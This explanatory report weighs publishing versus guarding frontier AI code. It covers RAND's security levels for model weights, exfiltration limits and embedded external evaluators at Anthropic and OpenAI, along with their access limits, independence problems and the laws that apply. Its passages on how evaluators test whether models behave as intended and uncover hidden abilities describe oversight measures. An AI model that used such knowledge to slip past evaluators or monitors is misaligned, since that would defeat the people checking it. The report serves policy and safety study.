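| Science and source code | Others can use and improve it | A closer race | Good in the near term, possibly harmful close to advanced AI |
| Safety methods | Every developer can adopt them | May reveal other information | Clearly good if little else leaks |
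| Capabilities and forecasts | Society and governments can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Builds trust and attracts support for widely shared goals | Few | Generally good |

A government that knows what a company's best model can do can see when to step in or take the company over. But publishing the code could leave less to take over, because developers in many countries would have it too. In a mathematical model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's capabilities. Telling a regulator what a new model can do may therefore be safer than telling everyone.

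A developer could also publish its code while AI is weak and stop later, as OpenAI has roughly done since 2015. Bostrom noted a drawback of this approach. If everyone knows that the developer can stop publishing at the critical moment, its early openness does not assure them that it will share the benefits.

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) proposed that a developer could publish the code for the objective, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the optimisation code, which determines how the system reaches it. The public could then check whether the objective represents society's values. Such a check is harder with today's models. The objective of the first stage of training, predicting text, is public but reveals little about values. In the later stages, the objective is spread over a huge number of practice tasks and scoring programs, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.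 The closest thing companies publish is a written description of how a model should behave, but outsiders can't tell from it what the training rewarded.

### What guarding code requires

People who want companies to guard their code more closely point out that a single theft can wipe out a lead. Wider access also makes it more likely that someone will misuse a dangerous capability. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. If hundreds of groups can make it, preventing its release requires every one of them to choose not to release it.

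RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At each level, a company can probably stop attacks up to a certain strength:

| Level | Strongest attacker that the company can probably stop | Approximate resources for one attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
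| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND did not think any company could reach the fifth level yet, and expected that doing so would take years of work and help from governments. Its advice included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

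A company can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its servers, but this is much less useful for protecting code or insights. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, while copying a hundred megabytes of training code takes less than two minutes. An employee who remembers an insight doesn't need to copy any data.

Most staff can use a model without a copy of its weights, but engineers can't improve training code without reading it. To protect an insight, a company has to control who hears about it. It can divide research into compartments, vet its staff and pay departing employees to wait before joining a rival.

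A Reuters story about OpenAI, carried by The Indian Express, describes a tension between security and speed. Five people familiar with the company said that staff had warned its leaders about weak controls, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Reuters adds that extra layers of security can delay research. One source said that in August an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Neither the company nor its critics gave a figure for how much stricter rules slow research.

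### The case for inspection

Better security prevents the public, as well as thieves, from seeing leading code. Supporters of inspection argue that a few outsiders could examine what everyone else can't see and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

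Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors the models its own staff use, which are the ones that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

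In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

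OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms are described in the evaluators' own announcements, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors can | No access to model architecture |
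| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relevant code and data, training results, some unreleased models | OpenAI may withhold information to protect intellectual property |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Several models, including at least one internal-only model, and selected safety tests | No publication of results about internal-only models |
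| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement seems to give broader access, but OpenAI's more explicitly includes code. ITPro quotes OpenAI as promising assessors "source code" among other resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR asked for much more in its October proposal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to the codebase, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

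OpenAI's programme also falls short of its September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack channels. Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before talking in depth to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

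The evaluators can at least report many of these limits. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see the results for models used only inside the company.

Another concern is whether evaluators are independent of the companies they inspect. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

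A small team needs more than access to understand a large company. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Six people would face the same problem reading a frontier company's entire codebase.

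By early December, the work had begun but most results were still to come. METR had been inside Anthropic since October. Transluce was due to spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December and ending in January. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project. The four assessments at OpenAI concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. The speed of automated research is not the stated subject of any of them, so OpenAI could pass all four while an intelligence explosion was under way.

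### Keeping inspectors from spreading secrets

An evaluator who works with several companies could carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Anthropic and OpenAI worried about this when they negotiated with evaluators, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. One person said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so the second measure would have to apply to individual staff rather than the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its rules, which presumably make evaluators wait before they work for a competitor.

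Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to a model:

- **Black-box.** Evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning.
- **Grey-box.** They also see some internal values and can train the model further on their own data.
- **White-box.** They can examine and change everything that happens inside the model while it runs.

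Deeper access makes it easier for evaluators to find a model's hidden abilities, but it also exposes more proprietary information. Evaluators can work out parts of a model's architecture even from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, where evaluators run approved tests and the system records each step. They can also give evaluators temporary accounts, show them sensitive documents only in a supervised room and limit each person to the information they need. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors in other industries already work under similar rules.

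More technical methods might allow checks without disclosure. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, a company could prove a statement about its training data without showing the data. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

These safeguards protect files better than ideas. A supervised reading room stops an evaluator from copying a program, but not from remembering a clever line in it. This may be why Anthropic kept its model architecture off limits while opening so much else. An inspector could still check how much AI has sped up a company's research without seeing the methods.

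Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have argued over such cases. If a company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can withhold the evidence that matters most. A right to appeal to someone independent would make inspection more credible than a right to complain in public.

### What the law can reach

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November programme, so the accord may have had some effect even without legal force.

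In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. The weaker act he signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The act also covers internal models, because companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state sees the companies' conclusions but gets no general right to read their code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published account of how it complies with this act and with European rules.

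The European Union has the strongest formal power over code. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access that includes source code. It can fine a company that refuses. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of such models also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code leaves "appropriate" vague, although it suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In 2025, evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

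But the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission may have no authority over a model that a company keeps for its own research.
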